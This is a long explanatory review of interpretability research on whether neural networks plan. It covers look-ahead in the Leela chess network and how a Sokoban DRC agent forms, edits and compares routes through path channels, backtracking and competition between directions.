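Look-ahead is therefore one influence on Leela's choice of move, and a learned, amortised preference can outweigh it. Researchers who find the look-ahead mechanism can't assume that Leela will play the move it supports, or that a bad move means Leela failed to look ahead.

In normal use, Leela's external search corrects most of these errors. The researchers varied how many positions the engine could examine and counted how often it played the correct first move in the forgotten puzzles. They compared the normal engine with one that took its move probabilities from layer 13.

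| Positions examined | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal output | 0.0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Layer 13 | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |

The search recovers the solution because it evaluates the position after the sacrifice, which the value head usually rates as winning. In 49 forgotten puzzles, the search that generates training targets did not rank the correct move first. In most of those, the value head rated the position after the sacrifice as lost, so the search visited it only a few times.

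## Changing the Sokoban network's plan

The chess interventions made Leela's choices worse by removing information about a future move, but they did not show Leela changing its present move to suit a different future move. Researchers have shown this kind of change in the DRC. The weights a probe uses to read a direction from a square's activations also specify how to edit those activations so that the probe reads a different direction. If the agent then behaves as the new direction implies, its behaviour depends on what the edit changed.

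### Two ways to write in a new step

For each label k (up, down, left, right or never), a probe has a list of weights w_k. It multiplies these by the activations g on a square and sums the results to get a score, the logit w_k · g. The label with the highest logit is the prediction. To make a square stand for a different step, Bush and colleagues add the weights for the new label to the square's activations:

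g′ = g + w_k

The logit for k rises by ‖w_k‖², the sum of the squared weights. This increase doesn't depend on the logit's starting value, so it may be too small to change the prediction if another label's logit starts much higher.

Taufeeque and colleagues instead choose a level α for the logit and make the smallest change that reaches it. With h for the activations and p for the probe's weights, they minimise ‖h′ − h‖² under the condition that h′ · p is at least α. Only movement along p affects the logit, so the solution contains no other movement:

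h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖²

Suppose ‖p‖² is 4, the current logit is 2 and α is 30. The logit is 28 short of α, so the formula adds 28/4 = 7 times p. Simple addition would add p once and raise the logit only to 6. If the logit were already above 30, the formula would change nothing. The researchers also set the logits of the other four labels to zero, which leaves the target label as the probe's only plausible output.

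With both methods, a weak edit has no effect on behaviour, while a very strong one produces activations unlike any that occurred in training, and the agent may then act at random.

### Sending the agent the long way round

Bush and colleagues built levels with one short and one long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. In half of the levels, both routes lead the agent to a region that contains all the boxes and goals. In the other half, three boxes are next to goals, and the agent can push the fourth to its goal by either route. The researchers designed 25 levels of each type and rotated and reflected them to make eight versions of each, for 200 levels per type.

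At every step, the researchers add the weights for "never" to the squares of the short route. They also add the weights for the appropriate direction to one square of the long route, either the first square the agent would step onto or the square where the box starts. They stop this second edit once the agent has stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. The intervention succeeds only if the agent solves the level by the long route.

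As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with random weights of similar overall size. The table gives the success rates for edits to each layer, averaged over five sets of weights.

| Route and weights | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent, random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
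| Box, random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random edits to the agent's route worked surprisingly often, and their success rates had standard deviations above 30 percentage points. The agent had only two routes, so any disturbance that spoiled the short one may have sent it down the other. The box edits in layer 3 are therefore the most convincing in one respect, because random edits there almost never worked.

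The decoded plans changed along with the behaviour. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the plan after four steps follows the long route. Part of this change is automatic, because the edits use the probe's own weights and so change its output on the edited squares. But the researchers wrote a direction on only one square of the long route, and the network produced the rest of the route. The agent had also moved by then, so its new position may have helped to produce the new plan.

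Steering an agent into a worse solution might just be a form of damage, so another experiment tested whether edits could make the agent play better. It used 200 levels like the corridor levels described earlier, in which pushing the nearest box onto its goal seals off another box. The agent solved none of these levels without thinking steps, but it solved most of them with enough steps. In one version, the researchers wrote only a later step, the agent's entry into the corridor, on the goal square at the entrance. In another, they marked the nearest box with a direction that would move it out of the way. Both kinds of edit let the agent solve levels it otherwise failed, much as extra thinking time did.

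The first version comes closest to the result missing from the chess work. Changing where the agent plans to walk later changes which way it pushes a box now. This edit worked very well in layer 2, where the box edit did no better than random weights. In layer 3, the box edit was more successful. Bush and colleagues infer that the network detects conflicts between planned steps in layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3. The network could detect this conflict with a learned rule that keeps boxes off squares the agent still has to enter, without comparing complete plans.

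### A test on standard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a more demanding test on the hard Boxoban levels, which offer no ready-made second route. They edited only the square where the box or agent currently stood. In each situation, they tried the three directions the network had not chosen and checked whether the agent's action changed to match. They also edited information about which box the agent will move next and which goal it will fill next, both of which probes could read.

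| Information edited | Probe's F1 | Average success | Best-case success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box directions | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent directions | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next goal | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The average covers about 24,000 edits. The best-case figure covers about 8,000 situations and counts each as a success if any of the alternatives worked without causing an obvious deadlock. A deadlock is a position from which the agent can no longer solve the level. The researchers introduced this measure because the agent seemed to ignore edits that would cause an obvious deadlock.

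The best-case figures are much higher than the averages partly because they count the best of three attempts, which would raise the success rate whatever caused the failures. If each box edit had an independent 49.3% chance of working, at least one of three would work in 1 − 0.507³ ≈ 87% of situations. The same calculation for agent directions gives 1 − 0.929³ ≈ 20%. Both results are close to the reported figures, so the gap between average and best-case success is not in itself evidence that deadlocks caused the failures.

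Editing the box direction at one square redirected the agent about half the time on average, a substantial effect given that many of the alternatives in these levels would have been bad moves. Editing agent directions had little more effect than editing the next box or next goal, although the probe read agent directions fairly accurately.

### Why the results for agent directions differ

The two papers seem to contradict each other. Edits to the agent's route worked in 90 to 99% of cases for Bush and colleagues, but in 7.1% for Taufeeque and colleagues. Several differences between the experiments contribute to this gap.

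The most obvious difference is in the levels. In the handcrafted levels, the long route also leads to a solution and loses the agent only a little reward. At an arbitrary step of a hard level, moving in another direction may run into a wall, undo the last step or make the level unsolvable. An edit there has to overcome whatever else in the network favours the original action.

Bush and colleagues also edited more squares than Taufeeque and colleagues, who edited a single square and left the rest of the agent's original route in place. Bush's team marked the whole short route as "never" at every step, so the network could not easily return to it. When they left these edits out and wrote only directions on the long route, success fell for both kinds of level, but much more for the agent's route than for the box's. They suspect that the network chooses where the agent walks largely by ruling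 squares out, while it builds box routes more by extending directions.

The probes are also trained on different labels. Bush and colleagues label how the agent enters a square, so their edits concern squares ahead of it. Taufeeque and colleagues label how the agent leaves a square, so they were editing the next action itself, which makes the low success rate more surprising.

A later finding accounts for much of the remaining difference. In the path-channels paper, Taufeeque and colleagues directly edited the channels that hold the agent's route, which changed the agent's action in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe. They explain that these channels affect the action only when the agent is not pushing a box, but that their test also included steps when it was. They attribute the probes' lower scores to the probes giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.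 A probe can predict well from such channels, but changing them does not change the agent's behaviour.

This fits the handcrafted levels well. In the levels with two paths for the agent, all the boxes are elsewhere, so the agent chooses between the paths while walking freely. In a hard level, the agent spends many of its steps pushing boxes or getting into position to push, and the box's planned route then largely determines what the agent does. Scoring the edits separately for steps with and without a push would test this directly.

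Because Taufeeque and colleagues used the same network and probes on simple levels as on hard ones, their simple-level results support this explanation. In one simple level, a single box stands next to a goal and the agent can reach it by two equally good paths. Without an edit, the agent walks three steps right, comes back and goes left. When the researchers wrote agent directions for either path at the first step, the agent followed that path. In other levels with several workable routes, agent directions had less influence and box directions guided the agent more effectively. The researchers conclude that box directions take priority and agent directions are secondary.

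The two results are therefore compatible. The agent's planned route can steer it, but mainly while it is walking between pushes, and editing a single square is often not enough to redirect it.

### Abandoned detours and refused pushes

Some edits work only while the researchers keep making them. In a nearly empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues used box directions to guide the agent along a detour for four steps, and it followed each one. When the edits stopped at the fifth step, the agent took a simpler route to the goal. The researchers report that this happens in most cases where they impose an inferior plan, but that an edit can determine which of two equally good plans the agent chooses.

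If the network evaluates its plans, it should keep an imposed plan that is as good as the alternative and drop one that is worse, but other processes would produce the same pattern. The edits changed only the square where the box stood at each step, so the network may never have held the whole detour as a plan. In that case, it had little to abandon when the edits stopped and could find a new route from the current board. The network would also stay on the chosen one of two equal paths without evaluating either, since after the first few steps that path is the shorter one.

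Better evidence would come from writing a complete, consistent detour into the network and then making no further changes. The wall-removal experiment described earlier comes close to this. The network had formed the longer route itself, and it switched to the new shortcut in only some of the examples. Bush and colleagues conjecture that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching for better ones. If so, it can replace a plan with a better one but does not reliably search for one.

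The pushes that the agent refuses are somewhat stronger evidence of evaluation. In an example from Taufeeque and colleagues, the edited square indicates a push that would put a box against a wall, although the box would later have to come away from the wall to reach its goal. The agent avoids this push, so something in the network must distinguish it from the harmless pushes that the agent accepts. By Bush and colleagues' lenient standard, avoiding a bad plan is a sign of evaluation.

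However, this evaluation could be very local. A rule against pushing a box to a wall that has no goal along it would block many such pushes without predicting the rest of the solution. The path-channels paper refers to "deadlock prevention heuristics" in the network, which fits this reading.

Taufeeque and colleagues also suggest that both effects may come from how they intervene. When they edit one square, the surrounding squares still contain the old plan. The box's square may indicate a push to the left while the squares to its right continue a route in the opposite direction, and this contradiction may make the network malfunction. That could explain why an edit fails or why its effect fades, but it does not readily explain why failures would occur mainly with pushes that cause deadlock, since a harmless push in a new direction also contradicts the old route. The researchers describe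 the link with deadlocks as an impression. Comparing success rates for harmful and harmless pushes would test it.

### Plans and thinking time during training

Bush and colleagues also looked for a link between plans and behaviour during training. They saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps, a fifth of the full run. They trained new probes for each copy, because the labels depend on how that version of the agent behaves. They also tested each copy on 1,000 medium levels and counted those it failed without thinking steps but solved with five.

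Copies gained little from thinking time when the probes decoded their plans poorly, and they gained reliably only once their plans were easy to decode. This held for both agent and box routes and in all three layers. The researchers also measured how much each copy's decoded plan improved between the first and fifteenth ticks of the thinking steps. The copies whose plans improved were also the ones that solved more levels when given thinking time.

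These results would have counted against the planning explanation if the agent had benefited from thinking time long before it had a readable plan, because something else would have had to explain the benefit. The second comparison is more specific than the first because it concerns what happens during the thinking steps.

But this correlation is weaker evidence than an intervention, because training changes the whole network at once. The agent gets better at nearly everything over the first 50 million steps, so any two abilities that develop in this period will appear related. Several parts of the planning process may develop at about the same time, and the correlation cannot separate their effects. In the other DRC, for example, Taufeeque and colleagues report in the path-channels paper that the weights through which competing directions suppress each other took on their characteristic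 pattern by about 19 million steps. The 50 copies also all come from one training run, so they are not 50 independent tests.

The measures also depend partly on the agent's general skill. An agent that wanders erratically is hard to predict, so probe scores can rise simply because its behaviour becomes more regular. An erratic agent is also unlikely to solve a medium level, however long it waits. Both measures would therefore rise with skill even if the decoded plan did not contribute to the benefit from thinking time.

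The relationship also may not last. In Taufeeque and colleagues' network, the benefit on medium levels later declined while the agent kept improving, so the size of the benefit is an unreliable measure of how much a network plans.

An intervention avoids these problems because it changes only selected activations and keeps the trained network and the level fixed. When the agent then enters a corridor it would otherwise have sealed off, a difference in general skill cannot explain the change.

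## The planning algorithm read from the Sokoban network's weights

When Bush and colleagues wrote a direction on one square of a long route, the DRC filled in the rest of the route. Their edits and probes don't show how it did this. The explanation has to lie in the weights, which turn each set of activations into the next. The DRC applies the same weights at every square of every board, so a rule found in the weights also applies to positions that nobody has tested.

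In the path-channels paper, first released as *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of this process, largely by hand, in the DRC from their 2024 work. Several standard methods did not work well on this network, including automated circuit discovery, which looks for the parts of a network that a behaviour depends on.

### Path channels

The researchers inspected all 96 of the DRC's channels and grouped them by what makes them active.

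| Group | What the activation marks | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Squares from which a box will move in one particular direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | Squares from which the agent will move in one particular direction | 10 |
| Combined path | Planned movement in two or more directions | 29 |
| Grid next action | The next action, at the agent's square | 4 |
| Pooled next action | The next action, repeated across the board | 4 |
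| Entity | Goals and, in some channels, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| Unlabelled | No clear meaning | 21 |

The 59 channels for box, agent and combined movement are the path channels. A route appears in them as a chain of active squares, each pointing to the next. Some channels mark a move with a strongly negative value instead of a positive one, and in many the map is shifted a square or two relative to the board. The researchers corrected for this shift before comparing channels.

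To check the labels, the researchers tried to reproduce each channel's activations from a weighted sum of simple features. Five features described the current board, and twelve described the next action and the future movements of the boxes and the agent. The reconstruction correlated with the real activations at 0.66 on average for box channels and 0.51 for agent channels. With only the current-board features, these correlations fell to 0.21 and 0.13. For entity channels, the correlation fell only from 0.77 to 0.71, as expected if those channels record what is already on the board. The box and agent channels therefore carry information about the future, but the labels leave much of their activity unexplained. Some of the gap arises because the features are yes-or-no values, while a channel's activation builds up gradually and can also include routes that the network later rejects.

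Each direction has several channels, partly because the network separates near moves from distant ones. Short-term channels predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels predict those roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead. The plan therefore includes some timing, though far less than the exact timetable that Bush and colleagues looked for with probes but did not find. The separation matters when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions. If the first box will leave the square to the right and the second will later leave it downwards, a single map of the route would mix up the two instructions.

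The researchers worked out how the second instruction waits its turn. At each tick, a ConvLSTM layer computes four gates, i, j, f and o, for every square and channel, and combines them as follows:

c = f · c_old + i · j

h = o · tanh(c)

Here c is the layer's internal memory and h is the activation that the other layers receive. The gates j and f lie between 0 and 1, while i and o lie between −1 and 1. In the example, the long-term "down" channel keeps sending activation towards the short-term "down" channel, but the active short-term "right" channel holds j close to zero. Because j multiplies i, little of the new activation gets through. Once the first box has moved right, the "right" activation disappears, j rises, and the short-term "down" channel becomes active.

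The memory c is less important than its name suggests. When the researchers replaced it with its average at the start of every step, the solve rate fell by 21%. When they did the same to h, or to any of the gates i, j and o, the network solved no levels at all. Most of what the DRC remembers from one step to the next therefore travels through h and the kernels that read it. (A kernel is a 3 × 3 grid of weights connecting one channel to another.)

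### From the plan to the next action

The network computes the box routes first and derives much of the agent's route from them. To push a box down, the agent must stand on the square above it, so one set of kernels copies the "box down" channel into an "agent down" channel one square higher. The agent channels then extend their own routes between the agent and the boxes. This agrees with what Bush and colleagues suspected from their probes.

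The agent's complete route contains many moves, and the four grid next-action channels isolate the next one. They combine the agent channels with a signal that marks the agent's square, and activation for one direction lowers the values for the other three. The pooled next-action channels take the highest value from each of these maps and copy it to every square of the board for the final block to use.

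To test this account, the researchers edited each group of channels on 10,000 game steps and counted how often they could make the agent take a different action. The last two rows give the best-case scores of the 2024 probes.

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Pooled next action | 99.7% |
| Grid next action | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement together | 88.1% |
| Box movement | 86.3% |
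| Agent movement | 53.2% |
| Box directions, using probes | 82.5% |
| Agent directions, using probes | 20.7% |

The near-perfect scores for the next-action channels provide little evidence about planning, because these channels feed almost directly into the output. They confirm that the researchers found where the network reads off its action. The 88.1% for movement channels is more informative, since these hold moves that may lie many steps ahead. The channels clearly improve on the probes for the agent, but for boxes the gain is less than four percentage points, which is within the combined margins of error.

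To find where the network keeps information between steps, the researchers used the narrower ablation described earlier, which removes only what a group of channels has built up over previous steps. On medium levels, ablating all 59 path channels this way lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Ablating a random set of 37 path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not by itself explain the difference.

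The DRC's long-term memory thus mostly stores routes, but a loss as large as 10.5% means that some information outside the labelled routes also persists and helps the network solve levels.

### How a route forms

The first segments come from the encoder, which processes the image of the board. The encoder contains no nonlinear step, so the researchers could merge its weights with those of the gates into a single 9 × 9 kernel from the image's colours to each channel. In the kernels for "box right", a box activates squares to its right and a goal activates squares to its left. The network therefore begins with short, unconnected segments leading out of boxes and into goals.

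Plan extension kernels then lengthen the segments. If "right" is active on a square, a forward kernel also activates it on the next square to the right, where a push would move the box. A backward kernel activates it on the square to the left, from which the box could have come. Other kernels add turns by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so routes tend to run straight until something blocks them.

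These patterns are clear in averages over many kernels but much less so in single ones. The researchers write that most of the kernels connecting "box down" channels to each other do not show the idealised pattern. The extension rule therefore describes what many kernels do together, not the function of a single component.

The network has several channels for the same direction in different layers. Each layer can extend a route, so the route can grow by more than one square in a step. On a 20 × 20 level, routes grew 7 to 10 squares from the box and the goal within the first four steps. This gives a reason why thinking steps help on levels with long solutions, since the routes from the box and the goal need time to meet.

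On their own, the extension kernels would continue routes through goals and into walls. The encoder and the entity channels prevent this by adding activation of the opposite sign where a route should end. In one example, the kernels for "right" also activate the box's square and the goal, and these negative contributions cancel that activation. The plan is updated during play in a similar way: after each action, the encoder registers the agent or box in its new position and cancels the step just taken.

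### Failed paths and competing directions

The same kernels that extend a route can also erase it. They pass on both positive and negative values, so if the far end of a route becomes negative, they carry that value back along the route and weaken it square by square. Since the network has kernels for both directions, a negative value at either end can spread to the other. Taufeeque and colleagues call this backtracking. A conventional search program backtracks by returning to an earlier choice and trying another option. The network does not return to an earlier choice, but the effect on the route is similar.

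*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes an earlier FAR.AI experiment that found a simpler, related process. A recurrent convolutional network trained on 9 × 9 mazes solved a 33 × 33 maze. Its output after each round suggests that it marked dead ends as negative and spread the negative values back to the nearest junction. If every branch but one had turned negative, the remaining branch was the way through. Each maze had only one path between any two points, so the network never had to choose between workable routes, whereas a Sokoban box often has several.

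When directions compete on the same square, the DRC selects one through what the researchers call a winner-takes-all mechanism. Kernels between the short-term channels make each direction subtract from the others. The gates then amplify the difference, so a small lead soon becomes nearly all-or-nothing. The long-term channels are not involved, so a plan for later can coexist with a conflicting plan for now.

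Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrated this on a level where a box could reach its goal equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appeared within the first step, with similar activations on the box's square. By the end of the second step, "down" had suppressed "right", because the network's weights slightly favour "down". When the researchers set the kernels between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

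### A small board worked by hand

This illustration uses invented numbers and much simpler arithmetic than the DRC's. A box is in the top left corner of the diagram, and the goal is three squares below it. The agent and the squares it would push from are outside the diagram.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | box | floor | wall |
| **Row 2** | floor | wall | wall |
| **Row 3** | floor | wall | wall |
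| **Row 4** | goal | wall | wall |

Each square has one number for "right" and one for "down". On the box's square, "right" starts at 1.0 and "down" at 0.8, so the wrong direction starts with the higher value. A separate segment starts from the goal, with "down" set to 1.0 on the square above it. The wall in row 1 has a fixed value of −2 for "right". In each round, every other number changes by half the sum of the previous values for the same direction on the squares just before and after it along that direction. These sums leave out the goal square's values.

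| Round | Right, from the box | Right, from the middle of row 1 | Down, from the box | Down, from row 2 | Down, from row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −1.00 | 1.25 | 1.80 | 1.45 |

In round 1, the segments from the box and the goal meet in row 2, which receives half of 0.8 and half of 1.0, for a total of 0.9. On the other route, the square beside the box receives half of 1.0 from the box's side and half of −2 from the wall, for a total of −0.5. These values reach the box's square in round 2. Half of the 0.9 from below raises "down" there to 0.80 + 0.45 = 1.25, and half of the −0.5 from the side lowers "right" to 1.00 − 0.25 = 0.75.

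Subtracting each direction's value from the other's and setting negative results to zero now leaves "down" at 0.5 and "right" at zero. The same subtraction in round 0 would have sent the box right. An agent makes this kind of mistake when it acts before the values have travelled far enough, and extra ticks correct it.

### The backtracking level

The real network does something comparable on a 20 × 20 level that the researchers built for the purpose. One route grows forwards from the box and another backwards from the goal. The backward route reaches a junction, D1, where it can go straight or turn. It goes straight because the kernels for going straight have larger weights. At D2 it hits a wall and turns, then continues to a second wall at D3.

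At D3 the gate o is strongly negative. Because h is the product of o and tanh(c), this reverses the sign of activation that would otherwise have extended the route. The negative value travels back from D3 towards D2 and eventually weakens the straight option at D1. The straight option had been suppressing the turn, so the turn then becomes active, and the route grows along the new branch until it meets the route coming from the box.

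To check that the negative values caused the change, the researchers replaced the activations on the wall squares near D3 with their absolute values. The network then kept the failed branch, and its final plan ran through the wall.

The researchers repeated the test on steps from 512 levels. They selected cases where a square's activation in the plan had fallen by more than half in one step, just after a neighbouring square's activation had turned negative. Making the neighbour's activation positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to cases they had not filtered out, where negative values in short-term channels had other uses, such as the competition between directions.

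This is good evidence that negative activation can erase routes in ordinary levels as well as in the level built to show it. But the intervention is stronger than necessary, because a positive value on the neighbouring square both removes the negative signal and gives the extension kernels positive activation to spread, which alone could preserve a route. Setting the value to zero would have separated the two effects. Because the cases were selected, the percentages also do not measure how often the DRC backtracks in normal play.

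### A partial transition model

The closest thing the DRC has to a transition model is spread across the extension kernels and the signals that stop them. The forward kernel for "right" encodes that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right, and the stopping signals encode that it cannot end up inside a wall, though the designers built in neither fact.

Convolutions can hold a complete transition model for a simple enough problem. *Value Iteration Networks* (2016), which describes the hand-designed planner that Guez and colleagues compared with the DRC, builds one from the classical equations

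Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = max over a of Q(s,a)

Q is the value of taking action a in state s, R is the immediate reward, P is the probability of reaching each next state s′, γ is a discount for later rewards, and V is the value of the best action. On a grid, the network keeps one channel for each action's Q. Its kernel weights correspond to the discounted probabilities γP, and V is the maximum over the channels. With each further round, rewards one step farther away affect the values.

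The DRC has a closely similar structure, with channels for each direction, kernels that carry numbers between squares linked by a move, and a competition that approximates taking the maximum. It learned this structure through training, although its convolutional design made such a solution easier to reach.

In value iteration, however, a state is a complete description of the situation. The DRC's kernels move one box from one square to the next, and Taufeeque and colleagues stress that the network handles each box separately and has no unified representation of the state. When pushing one box into a corridor cuts off another, a full transition model would produce a board on which the second box is stuck, while the extension kernels only lengthen the first box's route. The corridor experiments showed that the DRC takes some of these conflicts into account, but the kernels alone do not explain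 how.

The researchers also count how the network updates its plan after each action as part of the transition model. This is weaker evidence for such a model, because the game supplies the new board. The network only has to remove the step it has completed, which is easier than predicting the new board before acting.

### Activations that act like values

According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the path channels both store the plan and evaluate the options. A direction's activation determines whether it is kept over competing directions. The extension kernels adjust that activation according to what lies further along the route, strengthening it if the route connects to a goal and weakening it if the route runs into a wall. The network can also favour or discourage a route for any other reason by adding to the activation or subtracting from it.

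But these numbers differ from values in the usual sense. In reinforcement learning, a state's value is the reward an agent can expect from there on, so each extra step in Sokoban should lower it by 0.1. The researchers found no sign that path activations reflect the length of a route. The score for a whole plan also isn't stored in any one square, but is the balance reached as activations spread along the route in both directions. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the researchers' slides for the 2026 ICLR conference, describes what they found as "sort of a value function", which seems about right.

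The DRC does have an ordinary value estimate, computed by the final block and used in training. Taufeeque and colleagues think the block probably computes it by counting the active squares in the path channels, since a longer plan means more step penalties to come, but they do not report a test of this.

### The route that connects first

If the activations don't depend on route length, something else must explain why the DRC usually finds the shortest route. The researchers suspected that it keeps whichever route connects first. Routes grow at a limited speed, so the shorter one normally connects first, and competition between routes then suppresses the rest.

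To separate the effect of a route's length from the effect of when it connects, the researchers used a level with two routes from a box to its goal, one of 13 steps and one of 7. They wrote most of each route into the network's starting activations by hand, stopping each one two squares short of the goal. Both routes connected, and the network kept the 13-step route. That route had approached the goal in a straight line, and the straight kernels have larger weights, so it arrived with a higher activation. When the researchers instead stopped the long route three squares short and the short one two squares short, the network kept the 7-step route.

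The longer route won in the first result, so the network does not have a fixed preference for the shorter one. The shorter route won in the second. One missing square was enough to reverse the outcome, even though the total lengths stayed the same. When two routes connect at about the same time, their strength on arrival decides which one wins. This evidence comes from a single level and from activations that the network would not have produced itself, so it identifies a mechanism but does not show how often that mechanism leads to detours in practice.

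This account explains how training could reward short solutions without producing a measure of length in the network. On ordinary boards, the route that connects first is nearly always the shortest, so the reward does little to train the network to distinguish the two. The existence of these parts is not enough to settle whether such a process counts as search, or whether it makes the DRC an internal optimiser with a goal of its own.

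### Other training runs

The first version of the paper covered one trained network. The researchers were fairly confident that other DRCs would learn the same algorithm, mainly because several teams had independently trained such networks and seen similar abilities. In the published version, Taufeeque and colleagues add four networks trained with different random seeds, and so different starting weights, and report that their findings also hold for these networks. This makes it unlikely that path channels are an accident of one run. However, all five networks have the same design and play the same game, and a design that confines each kernel to neighbouring squares may strongly favour routes that grow one square at a time.

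The competition between directions takes shape in the first 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the full run. Most of the network's improvement on hard levels therefore came after that, presumably from better heuristics and better-tuned weights, although the researchers have not traced the later changes in the same detail.

### Why plans fade on large boards

The DRC was trained on 10 × 10 grids, where routes rarely need to be long. Under this account, if each extension passes on slightly less activation than it received, long routes should fade before they connect. The researchers saw this on a 40 × 40 version of the backtracking level, where the routes died out after 10 to 15 squares and the network failed the level.

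They then multiplied the kernels that carry h between layers and from one tick to the next by 1.2. Without further training, the network solved the backtracking level at sizes up to 40 × 40, whereas it had failed at 30 × 30 before the change. On the zig-zag levels from the 2024 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues, the largest size it could solve rose from 15 × 15 to 25 × 25.

A simplified calculation shows why such a small change can matter so much, and why a larger one can do harm. If a route keeps 80% of its activation with each square, 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 0.035 of it remains after 15 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the share kept per square to 96%, which leaves 0.96¹⁵ ≈ 0.54. Multiplying them by 1.4 raises it to 112%, and 1.12¹⁵ ≈ 5.5, so the activation grows with distance instead of fading. The real network has gates that limit such growth, but at 1.4 it still became unstable on the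 40 × 40 level. The plan got stuck in a loop, backtracking stopped working, and activations elsewhere changed chaotically from step to step. The published paper's main text says the factor of 1.4 solved that level, but its appendix says 1.2 did.

The repair is among the better evidence for the account, because the researchers derived it from the mechanism and it worked on boards 16 times the area of those in training. However, the successes come from only two families of hand-made levels. Scaling all the weights, or only the kernels of the path channels, worked less well. If fading routes were the entire problem, scaling only the path-channel kernels should have worked nearly as well as the repair, so other parts of the network probably need the same boost.

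### Behaviour without an explanation

The algorithm described so far accounts for how one box's route forms, but not for the order in which the agent works on several boxes. The agent sometimes pushes one box a few times, turns to another and then comes back to the first, which saves walking. The researchers do not know how or when the network decides to switch boxes.

The researchers also do not know what steers the routes as they grow. Routes tend to extend towards boxes and goals rather than evenly in every direction, as long as the box and goal are within about 10 to 15 squares of each other. At other times, moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can change the plan in ways unrelated to which plan is best.

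The 21 unlabelled channels, which the researchers treat as heuristics, may be part of the answer. The researchers believe that the network uses these channels more on difficult levels, and that they affect the agent's actions only through the short-term path channels. Labelled channels can also have effects that their labels do not describe. Removing one entity channel, which responds to boxes, goals and the agent, changed what happened in 18 of 20 levels.

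In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it forms plans. The agents had no access to the web or to Bush and colleagues' results. Du and Chung divided Bush and colleagues' paper into 11 findings, and the agents recovered about 76% of them. They did best at decoding future moves and worse at showing how plans form and affect behaviour. They did not discover that routes grow from both ends.

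## Do the networks compare alternative lines before choosing?

Jenner and colleagues tested Leela for look-ahead along a single line, so their experiments don't show whether it compares alternative lines, as a search would. In the forum post about the work, Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes does, but has only anecdotal evidence, which was hard to turn into systematic experiments. Jenner also describes how a network could look ahead without comparing lines. It could follow one promising line and, if that line ended badly, fall back on a move that generally looks safe, without working out what that move leads to.

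### Positions with two good lines

Cruz looked for signs that Leela compares lines in positions where it splits its probability between two first moves. From about 4.06 million Lichess puzzles, Cruz kept those in which Leela gave each of two moves at least 30%. After either move, Leela also had to give at least 70% to one reply and then at least 70% to one follow-up, so that each first move came with a fairly definite line. One of the lines had to be the puzzle's solution, three moves long and without a checkmate, since Leela seems to handle mates differently. The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares. Only 609 puzzles met all the conditions.

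As in the earlier patching experiments, each puzzle had an altered copy with one small change, such as a missing pawn. This time the change had to spoil both lines, so that both first moves stayed legal but Leela rated each much lower. Cruz then patched one square at a time and measured the effect on both first moves.

If the two lines are A and B, overwriting the target square of B's 1st move consistently raised the odds of A's 1st move, and vice versa. Overwriting the target square of B's 3rd move often had this effect too, even though that move is two turns away in a line Leela might not play. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one good line, and clearest in the groups of puzzles where head L12H12 matters most. Cruz's patching results cover four small groups of 36 to 111 puzzles, and in half to two thirds of the puzzles Leela's probabilities for the two 1st moves were not especially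 close.

Cruz concludes that Leela considers several move sequences. The shift from one line to the other is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 1. Leela gives each move a a score s(a) and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(a) = exp(s(a)) / Σ exp(s(b))

where the sum runs over all legal moves b. Suppose A and B each have 45% and the remaining moves share 10%. An intervention lowers B's score by 1 and changes nothing else. B's share of the total shrinks from 0.45 to 0.45/e ≈ 0.166, and the new total is 0.45 + 0.166 + 0.10 = 0.716. A now has 0.45/0.716 ≈ 63%, and its log odds have risen by about 0.73, although its own score never moved. Two entirely separate move scores would therefore produce the shift that Cruz observed.

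Log odds alone can't distinguish this from an interaction between the lines inside the network, but the ratio of A's probability to a third move's probability could. In the example, that ratio is the same before and after the intervention. If damage to line B also raised A's probability relative to that of unrelated moves, information about B would have to be affecting A's score.

Separate scores don't rule out search, because a simple search program also evaluates each candidate move on its own and compares only the final results. But in a search, each score depends on where its line leads, and the 3rd-move result is better evidence of this than the shift itself. Overwriting the square where B's 3rd move lands helps A, presumably by lowering B's score, so the score of B's 1st move seems to depend on B's continuation. The same holds for A. However, these results are averages over puzzles,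 so Leela might use A's continuation in some positions and B's in others, but never both in the same position.

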